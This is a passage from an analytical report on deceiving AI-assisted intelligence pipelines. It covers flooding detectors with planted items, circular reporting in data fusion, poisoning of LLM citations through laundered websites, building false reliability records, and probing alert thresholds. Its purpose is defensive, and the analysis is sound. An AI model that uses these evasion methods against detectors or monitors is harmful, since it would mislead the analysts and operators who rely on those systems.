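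Results from simpler tests may not carry over to analysts' work. Palmieri and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity in which GPT-4o scored 91%, against an average of 72% for human experts. But in an evaluation based on threat analysts' real workflow, no model met the analysts' standard for describing complex attackers or writing reports. Both tests measured ability, but resistance to deception could depend just as much on the task.

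Intelligence questions could be riskier than consumer ones because many fall into data voids, where there are few genuine pages, and Luo and colleagues' attack succeeded more often under those conditions. But an agency can restrict an agent to vetted collections and compare its findings with classified reports. To find out whether the added risk or these safeguards matter more for its own tools, an agency could use the researchers' method to plant false documents in a private copy of its collection.

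## Flooding collection with false or worthless material

A flood of false items can hide a true report even if nobody believes any of them, because checking them takes time that analysts need for other reports. This differs from planting a document to mislead a research agent, which can work only if the agent believes the document.

### How volume lowers precision

The precision of a detector is the share of its alerts that are real:

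precision = real alerts / (real alerts + false alerts)

Suppose a monitoring system collects 10,000 items a day, and 10 of them report real events that matter. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which gives 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Precision is 9 / 109, or about 8%. If analysts can check 200 alerts a day, they can check every alert and find all 9 events.

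Now an adversary adds 40,000 planted items a day, of which 5% trigger alerts. This rate is higher than for ordinary items because the adversary writes the planted ones to resemble what the detector is meant to flag. The extra 2,000 false alerts lower precision to 9 / 2,109, or about 0.4%, even though the detector works as well as before. Analysts who check 200 random alerts a day now find an average of 200 × 9 / 2,109, or about 0.85 real events a day, and on roughly four days in ten they find none.

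The analysts had time for 91 more alerts a day, which 1,820 planted items would use up, far fewer than 40,000. At 40,000 items a day, the backlog would grow by about 1,900 alerts daily. Checking alerts in order of arrival would not help, because after ten days a new alert would wait about three months for its turn.

Operators will probably respond by raising the detector's threshold. Suppose a stricter setting flags a tenth as many false and planted items but catches only 5 of the 10 real events. The analysts then face about 215 alerts and find four or five events a day. That is far better than 0.85, but the adversary has still hidden about half of what the analysts used to find.

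These figures don't account for analysts becoming less attentive. An analyst who sees only one real alert in every 234 has good reason to expect the next one to be false and may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, a problem called alert fatigue. Kelly Ihme's article in Small Wars Journal cites research in which people's minds wandered and their performance dropped during repetitive tasks. Ihme also notes a lack of peer-reviewed research on when AI adds to the mental load of open-source analysts, so the size of the effect in their work is unknown.

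### Operation Overload

Since 2023 a pro-Russian campaign has been sending false stories to the people whose job is to check them. Researchers call it Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679. The activist group Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP exposed part of it in January 2024. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) then described how it worked.

The operators first post a fake, often a short video with a news outlet's stolen logo, on Russian-language Telegram channels. Pro-Kremlin websites, including the Pravda network, repeat the story, and accounts on X send it to journalists and fact-checkers and ask whether it is true. Finally, emails from supposed concerned citizens link to the earlier posts. The same story may appear as a video, a photo of graffiti and a screenshot of an article, so a fact-checker who looks for other evidence finds material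 that seems to support it.

The accounts on X targeted more than 800 organisations. The number of emails is much less certain. *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster, 2024) estimates that the operators sent 71,000 between January and September 2024. The estimate is the number of emails CheckFirst received multiplied by the 245 addresses on a list the operators used, which assumes that every address received every email.

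Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* gives a later estimate of up to 170,000 emails since September 2024. This estimate probably rests on the same assumption, because CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the third report on the campaign, counts just over 700 recorded emails, and 700 times 240 addresses is about 170,000. If the assumption is right, each address received about three emails a day, which is a nuisance for a newsroom but far fewer than in the example above.

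AI tools made the fakes cheaper to produce. Gilbert reports that researchers found 230 separate fakes from July 2023 to June 2024, and 587 in the eight months to May 2025. The monthly rate rose from about 19 to 73, though some of the increase may reflect better searching. The researchers attribute the increase to free consumer tools for making images and cloning voices. One video used footage of a French academic discussing a science prize, but made the academic appear to urge Germans to riot. The operators did not use AI to write the emails.

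It is unclear how much the campaign aimed to exhaust fact-checkers and how much it aimed to get publicity. When the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one email in February 2024, the sender asked whether its work could reach as many people as possible. Even an article that calls a story false spreads it further. The aim of wasting checkers' time is inferred from the pattern of messages, though the campaign could have had both aims.

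The campaign did create work for fact-checkers and news outlets. Atanasova and colleagues collected 250 of their articles on about 50 of the fakes, and some fakes were the subject of dozens of articles. If each article took half a day, the total was 125 working days, but nobody has published the actual hours. Much of the work was duplication, which the organisations could have avoided by sharing their results.

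SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in Southeast Europe took the first emails for genuine questions, then learned to recognise the dramatic wording and long lists of links, and warned one another. Darvin Murić of the Montenegrin group Raskrinkavanje regretted every minute wasted on the emails, but they had not disrupted the newsroom's overall work.

The campaign has had little measurable success with the public. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found that X removed 73% of sampled posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first, while TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90%. ISD saw no substantial engagement from real users with the posts that remained. Thirteen TikTok accounts had drawn 3 million views by then, according to Gilbert, but ISD suspects that bots produced most of the campaign's apparent popularity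 there and on X. Fact-checkers may still have to examine videos that nobody else watches, and these figures don't measure that burden.

The campaign has continued. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) counts 141 different videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026, with false claims about 53 politicians. In November the campaign turned to Spain's election, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Meanwhile, fact-checkers have less money to rely on. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organisations surveyed described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. If there are fewer people to check fakes, the queue can overflow even if the number of fakes stays the same.

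### Evidence from military and intelligence collection

Armed forces have long flooded each other's sensors. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. There is little public evidence that open-source collection has been flooded in the same way, and there appears to be no published case of a flood of false posts or pages causing a military analysis pipeline to miss something.

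Operation Overload comes closest to flooding intelligence collection with false or worthless material. The 2024 list of its email targets includes the investigative group Bellingcat and the internet domain of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. But emails to a public address are very different from false items in an intelligence feed. The invented ships around Hormuz also took time to check, though nobody has shown that their creators wanted to overload anyone.

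Krohley (2025, *Anchoring Intelligence*) argues that automated influence campaigns will bury the real information in the open sources that feed Maven and similar systems, and that this has already begun. Krohley describes Chinese campaigns run by AI agents but names no military system that produced a wrong finding because of them. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that these systems are safe, because flooding is harder to notice afterwards than a successful lie.

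Krohley recommends using AI agents to filter the mass of incoming material, and having soldiers and academics in the field send in structured reports of what they see. An adversary can't easily add thousands of reports to the ones sent from the field. However, field reporting offers little help in places that a country's own people can't reach, which are often where analysts depend most on open sources.

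### Sorting the flood with software

Software makes it cheap to produce 40,000 false items, but it also lets the defender sort them without reading each one.

Deduplication groups items that make the same claim, so an analyst checks the claim only once. If the 2,000 planted alerts consisted of 20 stories in 100 versions each, grouping them would leave about 129 alerts, and the analysts could again check everything. The software has to compare claims, because Operation Overload's mix of videos, graffiti and screenshots would get past a program that only compares files. Deduplication fails if a language model invents 2,000 different events. It can also cause analysts to miss a true report. If one genuine picture of tanks at a station is grouped with 99 fakes, an analyst who disproves the first three will probably dismiss the rest.

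Source limits cap the number of alerts that one account or website can raise in a day. If 50 accounts had posted all 2,000 planted alerts, a limit of one each would have cut them to 50. An adversary with thousands of accounts can avoid the limit, as in a Sybil attack on a map. A limit that low would also block most of the updates from a local reporter who posts 30 true ones during an attack. Exempting trusted accounts solves that problem, but an adversary who steals a trusted account can then post without limit.

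Ranking puts the alerts most worth checking at the top of the queue. A simple rule is:

priority = chance that the alert is real × value of knowing / minutes needed to check it

Suppose one alert has a 2% chance of showing a brigade leaving its base, which the agency values at 500 points, and takes 10 minutes to check. Its priority is its expected value divided by the checking time, or 1 point per minute. Another alert has a 60% chance of showing a routine exercise worth 5 points and takes 5 minutes to check, so its priority is 0.6. The analyst should check the brigade alert first, even though it is less likely to be right. But an adversary can exploit this rule by making a false item about a brigade's departure instead of an exercise, which raises its priority.

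ISD applied a similar idea to Operation Overload, advising researchers to write about the campaign only when it attracts real users, changes tactics, or yields enough data to help others detect it. This saves effort and denies the operators publicity, but it would be a poor rule for an intelligence agency, because a post that only one witness shared can be important.

Checking a random sample of what the software discarded can reveal a common mistake, such as a filter that drops every post in one dialect, but is very unlikely to find a discarded report of a rare event. With the flood, the detector in the example discards almost 48,000 items a day. If analysts check 20 of them a day for a month and find no errors in 600, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, but that still allows for up to about 240 wrongly discarded items a day. A better test for rare events is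 to insert copies of past real reports, labelled in a hidden field, and count how many reach an analyst. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

Engineers can also train a filter to recognise the flood, but this gives the adversary some control over what the filter discards. Suppose the planted items all describe tanks at railway stations. A filter trained on them might remove 99% of the 2,000 planted alerts, along with 6 of the 9 real ones because they also mention tanks and stations. About 123 alerts would remain, 3 of them real. Precision would rise from 0.4% to 2.4% and the queue would clear, so the filter would look successful even though it had discarded two-thirds of the real alerts. An adversary who planned to move tanks by rail could design the flood to make the filter discard real reports of the movement.

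People can also get used to harmless material. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian fact-checking group Raskrikavanje warned in SEE Check that staff might receive harmless emails for months and then click on one that carried spyware. Electronic Health Reporter's *Cybercriminals deploy creative, laser-focused tactics to bypass traditional email defenses* describes "list bombing", in which criminals sign a victim up to hundreds or thousands of mailing lists and use the resulting messages as cover.

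### The cost of producing and checking an item

Ihme argues that false information takes at least as much effort to manage as useful information. In practice, the effort depends on how quickly someone can recognise the information as false. Nobody has published the real costs of flooding collection, so the following prices are invented.

If a planted item costs one cent to make and 5% pass the detector, each false alert costs the adversary 20 cents. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and needs 10 minutes to check an alert, each check costs $10, 50 times as much. Checking all 2,000 alerts would cost $20,000 a day, compared with $400 to produce the flood. But if the fakes are crude enough for an analyst to dismiss each one in five seconds, a check costs about 8 cents, and the adversary spends more than the defender. The fact-checkers in Southeast Europe seem to have benefited from quicker checks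 once they recognised the emails.

Grouping alerts by story also lowers the cost of checking them. If the 2,000 alerts contain only 20 stories, checking each story once costs $200, plus the software's running costs. The adversary can regain the advantage by making each item describe a different event convincingly enough to need a full check. Platforms can also raise the adversary's costs. If X removed 73% of the planted posts before the pipeline collected them, the adversary would have to publish almost four times as many to get the same number into the pipeline.

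A flood can also reveal the adversary's interests. A sudden burst of false reports about one railway line suggests that someone wants to draw attention to it or hide something there, and an agency could respond by ordering a satellite image. To avoid this, the adversary would have to flood collection with false reports about many places all year. At the example's prices, covering ten places would cost about $1.5 million a year, which a state could easily afford.

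## How data fusion makes one false source look like several

Grouping a hundred versions of one story saves analysts time and keeps software from counting them as a hundred independent sources. This error, called circular reporting, occurs when several outlets repeat one original claim and someone counts the repetitions as separate confirmations. An adversary needs only a handful of items to cause it, because data fusion multiplies the effect of reports that seem to agree.

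### The arithmetic of five reports

A common way to fuse reports is Bayes' rule, a formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Each report has a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the report if the event is happening / chance of the report if it isn't

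Suppose a post about tanks at a railway station appears on 40% of days when tanks are there and on 10% of days when they aren't. The post's ratio is 4. To combine several reports, the software multiplies their ratios:

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

An analyst initially estimates a 1% chance that an armoured brigade is gathering at the station. Five reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise from 1/99 to 4⁵/99, or 1,024/99, which is a chance of about 91%.

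This multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that once you know whether the tanks were there, one report tells you nothing more about whether the others will appear. Honest witnesses can meet this condition and still agree, because they may all have seen the same tanks. But suppose four of the five accounts automatically repeat whatever the first one posts. Once the first account posts, the copies appear whether or not the tanks exist, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The correct odds are 4/99, a chance of about 4%.

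Many reports fall between a copy and a separate observation. An editor who calls the station before republishing a post might repeat 80% of true posts and 40% of false ones. The editor's article has a ratio of 2, so it deserves some weight, but less than a new witness.

A good sensor can reduce the error without eliminating it. Suppose a radar satellite passes over the station and detects no vehicles, though it would have detected the brigade 95% of the time. If it never reports vehicles at an empty station, this result has a ratio of 0.05. The correct estimate falls from 4% to about 0.2%, but the careless one falls only from 91% to about 34%. If the adversary then adds three more copies, the careless estimate rises to 97%, even though the copies contain no new information about the station.

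### How copies lose their origin

The five reports could all come from one false picture posted on Telegram. A local channel copies the picture without credit, and a foreign news site translates the channel's caption. A commercial alert service that monitors the site notifies its customers. That night, an agency's language model includes the alert in a summary, which the software stores in the database. The next day's search returns the summary as a new document.

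Each step removes a clue that the reports share a source. Translation defeats software that looks for repeated wording. Platforms often recompress pictures and strip their metadata, so the copy no longer matches the original file. Alert companies have commercial reasons to keep their sources private, and two vendors can resell the same feed under different names. The stored summary names the agency as its author, so it may be the hardest copy to recognise and could receive more trust than the stranger's post it came from.

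*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a review of methods for choosing between conflicting sources, points out that several sources may copy one original, either directly or through a chain of other copiers. Twitter users may also report other people's observations as their own, which leaves no link or credit for software to follow and makes the copy look like an eyewitness account.

### Iraq, 2002–03

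People made the same mistake long before language models. *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in a US presidential commission's 2005 report, describes how American agencies came to believe that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Their main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service questioned. The Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to check whether he was telling the truth, because it saw itself as only a conduit.

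In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate attributed its claim about the factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, three people had supplied one report each. One later withdrew his account, and another was already known to be a fabricator. Defense HUMINT had warned about him in May 2002 but not recalled his report, so analysts began using it again in July. After the war, investigators found no evidence of any mobile weapons programme, and in May 2004 the CIA formally judged Curveball's reporting to be fabricated.

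Some of the apparent confirmation was accurate but had little value. Other intelligence confirmed that certain buildings were where Curveball said they were. A CIA officer objected that this showed only that he had been there, and that he might have taken some details from public sources. A liar who had visited the site would describe its buildings as well as an honest witness, so the match had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

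The agencies also had an equivalent of the radar pass in satellite images of one site, which showed a wall across the path that the mobile trailers supposedly used. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the idea wasn't absurd. But such a wall was more likely if the story was false than if it was true, so the analysts should have lowered the probability they gave it.

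Senior officials did not realise how much depended on one man. A CIA division chief who heard in 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other reporting supported the conclusion. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefing, where repeated articles on one subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

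The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger is closer to circular reporting, because it passed between governments. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* dates the CIA's first report of a deal to 15 October 2001 and a second, more detailed report to 5 February 2002. A third followed, and all three came from the same foreign service. The International Atomic Energy Agency later examined documents describing the deal and quickly found that they were forged. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA concluded that the original reports were based on the forged documents and recalled all three in April 2003.

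France also seemed to have evidence. Talking Points Memo, citing a Senate committee's report, reports that the US government learned on 4 March 2003 that the initial French assessment was based on the same documents. It also says that the foreign service that had informed the CIA was Italy's. Someone who counted the French, Italian and American assessments as three confirmations would have counted one set of forgeries three times.

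Britain may have had other grounds for its claim, since an official British review led by Lord Butler concluded that it was not based on the forged documents (PBS, 2004). The American evidence also included a conversation with a former prime minister of Niger, who thought an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss uranium in 1999. Software that deleted every report about Niger after the forgeries came to light would have removed this evidence too. The CIA instead asked whether the remaining reports were enough, and in June 2003 decided they were not.

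### One organisation behind 437 links

An influence operation can deliberately create the appearance of many sources. The Demos study mentioned earlier, *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and it presents itself as a human rights group. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German.

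Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation*, a summary of the study, that the models cited the organisation's material through 437 unique links across a network of sites that reinforced one another. The researchers call the technique synthetic laundering. An analyst who checked the addresses would see different websites, but all of them carried one organisation's material.

The 437 links come from 3,000 answers. The total does not show how many links a typical answer contained, or whether a model gave a claim more weight because several sites carried it. Other experiments suggest that some models would, since several apparently independent pages persuaded Gemini 3 Flash much more often than one page did. The tested models also differ from the products many people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that its model in the study had been available only to developers and had since been retired.

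### Tracing reports to their origins

The most direct remedy is to count origins instead of reports. Software can do this with a graph in which each item in the database is a point, with an arrow to every item it came from. The alert about the station points to the news site, the news site to the local channel, and the channel to the first Telegram post. The software follows the arrows back until it reaches items with no known source. All five reports lead to the same post, so the software multiplies the odds by 4 only once.

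If the first post turns out to be false, the software can also follow the graph's arrows forward and flag every alert and summary that relied on it. Such flags would have helped analysts in 2002 who used the known fabricator's report without realising that Defense HUMINT had disowned him.

Some arrows will be missing, and treating every item without one as a new origin would again make one source look like several. It is safer to give such items no extra weight until someone finds out where they came from, though this delays the use of genuine eyewitness reports. Arrows can also be false. Miller reports that the Russian organisation's pages contained fabricated chains of attribution, so a graph built from the sources that pages cite could record origins that don't exist. A graph also can't show that one person wrote several posts if those posts have no earlier source.

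### Discounting reports that tend to agree

When software can't trace the copies, it can estimate how strongly the sources' errors move together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of sources is then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports. The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be as precise as the average of these correlated ones. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many reports arrive. This makes the discount useful against an adversary who can add copies with almost no effort.

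As a rule of thumb, the software can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number. In the station example, 4 to the power of 1.67 is about 10, so the odds become 10/99 and the estimate about 9%. This is much closer to the correct 4% than the careless estimate of 91% was, but still too high because the true correlation was 1.

The formula assumes that every report is equally accurate and that every pair of reports has the same correlation. Suppose nine reports copy one post and a tenth comes from a separate witness, making two sources in all. The average correlation between pairs is 0.8, so the formula gives 10/8.2, or about 1.2 sources, and the witness adds only about 0.2 to the count. Grouping the known copies first, then discounting only for connections that remain uncertain, works better.

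Someone also has to estimate ρ, usually from past errors. An adversary can defeat that estimate by running accounts that post different small errors for months and then post the same false claim on the same day.

### Combining tracks when the correlation is unknown

Position estimates for ships, aircraft and vehicles raise the same problem in a different form. Two stations may each report where a tanker is, with a variance that measures the expected squared error. If their errors are independent, software adds the inverses of the variances:

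1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and P is the variance of the combined one. If P₁ and P₂ are both 1 square kilometre, P is 0.5 square kilometres. That is too small if the stations share an error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several ways they can come to share one, such as using the same map or feeding one station's measurements into the other's estimate before fusion.

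*State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two robots take turns sending each other their estimates and treat each one they receive as new. Suppose two stations did this with the tanker, each starting with a variance of 1 square kilometre. After the first exchange, the receiving station calculates a variance of 1/2. It sends its estimate back, and the other station calculates 1/3. Further exchanges reduce the variance to 1/5, then 1/8, and after six exchanges it is 1/21. That implies a typical error of about 220 metres, although neither station has taken another measurement. The actual typical error is still about 700 metres if their original errors were independent, and one kilometre if they were identical.

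Covariance intersection, which Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, avoids this by giving the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the combined variance as small as possible. When it calculates the new position, it applies the same weights to the two positions as to their variance terms. If both variances are 1, P is 1 for any ω, so the two stations could exchange estimates repeatedly without reducing it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same figures to explain that the method adds no precision when the relationship between the errors is unknown.

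The method can still gain precision if the estimates are precise in different respects. Suppose one station has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.8 in both directions. Assuming independence would give 0.9. Not knowing the correlation doubles the variance in this example, and the effect can be larger. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the method's upper limit on the error is very conservative. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as a mature field and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

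Covariance intersection does not protect against a source that understates its error. Suppose a false track has a stated variance of 0.01 and a genuine radar track has a variance of 1. If the errors are the same in every direction, putting all the weight on the false track gives the smallest combined variance. The software therefore has to check whether the two tracks are compatible before fusing them. If each has a stated error of a kilometre or less and they are 40 kilometres apart, at least one is wrong, and any average would give a position that matches neither track.

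*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends two other precautions. Stations can share only the difference between a new measurement and the prediction, which is less likely to repeat old information than a complete estimate. Operators can also compare the system's stated errors with its actual errors. If 95% of ships should be within 2 kilometres of their estimated positions but satellite images show that only 60% are, the system may be counting some measurements twice, though a timing fault could have the same effect.

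### Learning which sources to trust

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate which sources are reliable without knowing the right answers in advance. A typical algorithm starts by giving every source equal weight and provisionally accepting the most popular answer to each question. It then scores each source by how often that source agrees with the accepted answers, and repeats the vote with more weight for higher-scoring sources. The new answers change the scores, so the algorithm repeats the scoring and voting until the answers and scores stop changing.

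Copying can corrupt the first vote and everything that follows. In an example in *Data Fusion* (2015), two of five sources copy a third. If that source makes a mistake and both copiers repeat it, the false answer wins by three votes to two. The two honest sources then receive lower reliability scores, even though their answer was correct.

More advanced algorithms look for copying at the same time. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that shared errors are the best clue because independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.4%. If one always copies the other, the chance is 20%. A shared error therefore multiplies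 the odds of copying by 50, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 0.8/0.64, or 1.25.

A source may also copy only part of its material. If it is much more accurate on the items it shares with another source than on the rest, it probably copied the shared items from that source. The algorithm then reduces the weight of the suspected copies, repeats the vote and updates its estimates of accuracy and copying.

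These methods work best when the sources answer many of the same questions and someone can eventually check some of the answers. Reports about a closed military area may meet neither condition. If the adversary controls most of the sources from the start, the algorithm can also rate the false account as true and the honest minority as unreliable.

### Why a deceiver may tell the truth first

An algorithm that gives more weight to accurate sources gives a deceiver a reason to be accurate for a while. In the station example, a source that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there are tanks, has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A source that is right 99% of the time has a ratio of 99. One report from the 80% source would raise the chance of a brigade at the station from 1% to 4%, while one from the 99% source would raise it to 50%. Two such reports, wrongly treated as independent, would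 raise it to 99%.

The record need not be hard to build. A simple estimate of accuracy is (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2), so 98 correct reports in a row produce a score of 99%. Most of those reports could be about train delays or events that the opponent already knows about. In the Second World War, British officers likewise had their double agents pass true information to the Germans so that the Germans would believe false reports later.

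One exposed lie lowers such a score only from 99% to 98%, and the source's next report could still raise the estimated probability of a claim from 1% to about 33%. A long record also hides coordination. If two accounts are each right 99% of the time, a shared correct answer raises the odds that one is copying the other by a factor of only about 1.01, so they look like independent observers until they tell the same lie.

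*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack of this kind on a standard algorithm that estimates the reliability of crowd workers while combining their answers. The malicious workers changed the results but behaved enough like normal workers to avoid a low reliability score. The study concerned crowdsourcing, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against an intelligence agency's sources.

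An agency can make a deceptive track record harder to build by crediting a source only for reports that were hard to guess and that arrived before the news was public. It can also score each subject separately, so that a hundred accurate posts about train delays add nothing to a source's credibility on troop movements. After a serious lie, it should review the source's whole history instead of just subtracting a point.

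### When another sensor does protect

Fusion makes deception harder when the adversary also has to fool a sensor that doesn't depend on the first report. Radar images exposed the false ship tracks because they didn't rely on broadcast positions. At the station, whoever planted the post would also have to put something on the railway tracks that looked like a brigade on radar. That would require vehicles or decoys and people to move them, giving real witnesses more chances to notice.

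Agreement from the radar is then much stronger evidence than another post. Suppose the radar reports vehicles, and it gives a false alarm on 5% of passes over an empty station. Its ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Together with the single post, the radar report raises the chance from 1% to about 43%, whereas four copies of the post should have left the estimate at 4%.

A radar image is not an independent check on a post if the post influences how the image is interpreted. This can happen when software tells the person interpreting a blurred image to expect the tank brigade described in the post. An agency can avoid this by having someone interpret the image before seeing the post. It also has to consider what could fool both sources at once. A passer-by could honestly photograph a row of good decoys that also produce a strong radar return, and both sources would be wrong even though neither copied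 the other. An infrared sensor that detects warm engines might reveal the decoys, unless the adversary had heated them too.

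## Steering an opponent's machine-assisted decisions: reflexive control

Heated decoys might convince an opponent that a brigade is at a station, but the deceiver gains little unless the opponent then makes a decision that helps the deceiver, such as sending its reserves there. Reflexive control is a theory of how to bring about such decisions. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, introduced the term in the 1960s, and Soviet officers developed the idea for military use.

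According to *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004), the controlling side first studies how its opponent sees a situation and chooses what to do, then supplies information that leads the opponent to make the desired choice, seemingly of its own accord. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian officer whose work Thomas describes, called the opponent's knowledge, habits and experience a "filter" because commanders use them to separate true reports from false ones. The controlling side's main task is to find the filter's weak point. Thomas adds that the filter now includes computers as well as people.

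One of Thomas's examples comes from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin occupied the parliament building. Police reputedly let protesters overrun a communications post. At the same time, military authorities broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing the parliament's speaker. Within minutes the speaker and another leader came out and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

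Leonenko also described degrees of reflex. A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has degree zero. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent isn't modelling it in return, has degree one, and so on. In this theory the side with the highest degree is most likely to win, but thinking too many steps ahead can also fail. Suppose an army wants to lure its opponent into a trap, and the opponent attacks wherever it sees the fewest tanks. Hiding the tanks will work. But if the army expects a suspicious opponent and displays its tanks as a double bluff, this opponent will stay away.

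Unlike ordinary disinformation, which succeeds if people believe it, reflexive control succeeds only if the opponent makes the wanted decision. Martínez Pontijas (2020), in *Control reflexivo*, calls disinformation a fundamental part of reflexive control but not the same thing. True information can also lead the opponent to that decision. Jamming counts as steering only if the opponent's response to the lost signal is predictable, for example if the opponent always sends a patrol aircraft when a radar is jammed.

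Many writers use the term "reflexive control" more broadly. *The Need for Emotional Cues Analysis in OSINT in Countering Reflexive Control* (Mitrakiev and Dimitrov, 2024) presents Vasara's model, which includes a "destructive" form, such as overloading an opponent's decision-making. The model lists decision-support systems among the possible targets.

### Choosing signals to fit a rule

In a simple formal version, the opponent follows a rule *f* that turns the signals it sees into an action:

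action = f(g, x)

Here g stands for the genuine signals that the opponent can still see, and x for the signals that the deceiver adds. The deceiver looks for an x that satisfies two conditions:

f(g, x) = wanted action, and cost of x ≤ budget

The deceiver rarely knows the opponent's decision rule exactly, so it picks the input within its means that is most likely to produce the action it wants. The rule can also depend on what the opponent thinks it stands to gain. *Reflexive Control* (de Goeij, 2023) describes the method as changing an opponent's perception of its utilities, meaning the value it places on different outcomes.

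Russian mathematicians have developed a fuller theory of reflexive games, in which each player acts on beliefs about the other players' beliefs. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) dates the first full account of the theory to a 2003 work by Novikov and Chkhartishvili. The paper compares the theory with Western work on belief hierarchies and on information design, the study of how to influence people's choices by deciding what they learn.

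### An alert threshold

Jacob Simpson's 2020 article in The Forge, an Australian Defence website, describes a hypothetical enemy system that treats a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of a coming attack. Suppose such a system monitors two airfields, one in the north and one in the south, that each normally handle 20 flights a day. It raises an alert when either handles more than 30, and the commander sends a reserve brigade towards that airfield.

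The adversary plans to attack from the south and needs 160 extra flights to prepare. Adding eight a day takes 20 days, but it keeps the southern airfield's daily total at 28, which triggers no alert. The adversary then adds 15 flights in the north for one day, raising the total there to 35, and the reserve goes north.

To make this work, the adversary has to know that the software counts flights, where the limit is and how the commander responds to an alert. It also has to keep other sensors from detecting the cargo in the south. If the limit is really 25, the southern flights will raise an alert on the first day.

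Past reactions can reveal the limit. Suppose the adversary knows only that the limit is a whole number from 21 to 36. It holds an exercise with 29 flights and watches whether the reserve prepares to move. Either result rules out half of the 16 possibilities. Each later exercise can halve the remainder, so four exercises are enough to find the limit.

That assumes the adversary can see every reaction. If the reserve visibly reacts to only 60% of alerts, and never without one, then seeing no reaction to the first exercise still leaves a 29% chance that it raised an alert. If two more exercises of the same size also draw no visible reaction, the chance falls to 6%. At three exercises per step, finding the limit could take 12 exercises, which the opponent might notice.

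An adversary can also exploit a system that learns from recent data. Suppose the system's alert limit is always 50% above the average number of daily flights over the previous 30 days. If the adversary flies 29 flights a day for 30 days, the limit rises to 43.5. After another 30 days at 43 flights, it is 64.5, and the adversary can fly 60 a day, three times the original number, without an alert. Simpson compares this with slow attacks on computer networks, in which an intruder increases its activity so gradually that the security software learns to treat it as normal. A defender can catch the increase by also comparing flights with an older, fixed baseline.

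### Does software make steering easier?

Leonenko argued in 1995 that a computer can expose a deception by quickly comparing data and calculating options, but that it lacks the intuition that might make a person suspicious.

Machine-assisted decisions are arguably easier to steer if the rules stay stable, because a deceiver can then rely on earlier tests. In the example, with one exercise a week, the 12 tests and 20 days of flights would take 104 days. The 18th Airborne Corps revised Maven on a 90-day cycle, so the limit might have changed by then. Language models are also less consistent than fixed thresholds, as Grok's contradictory answers showed.

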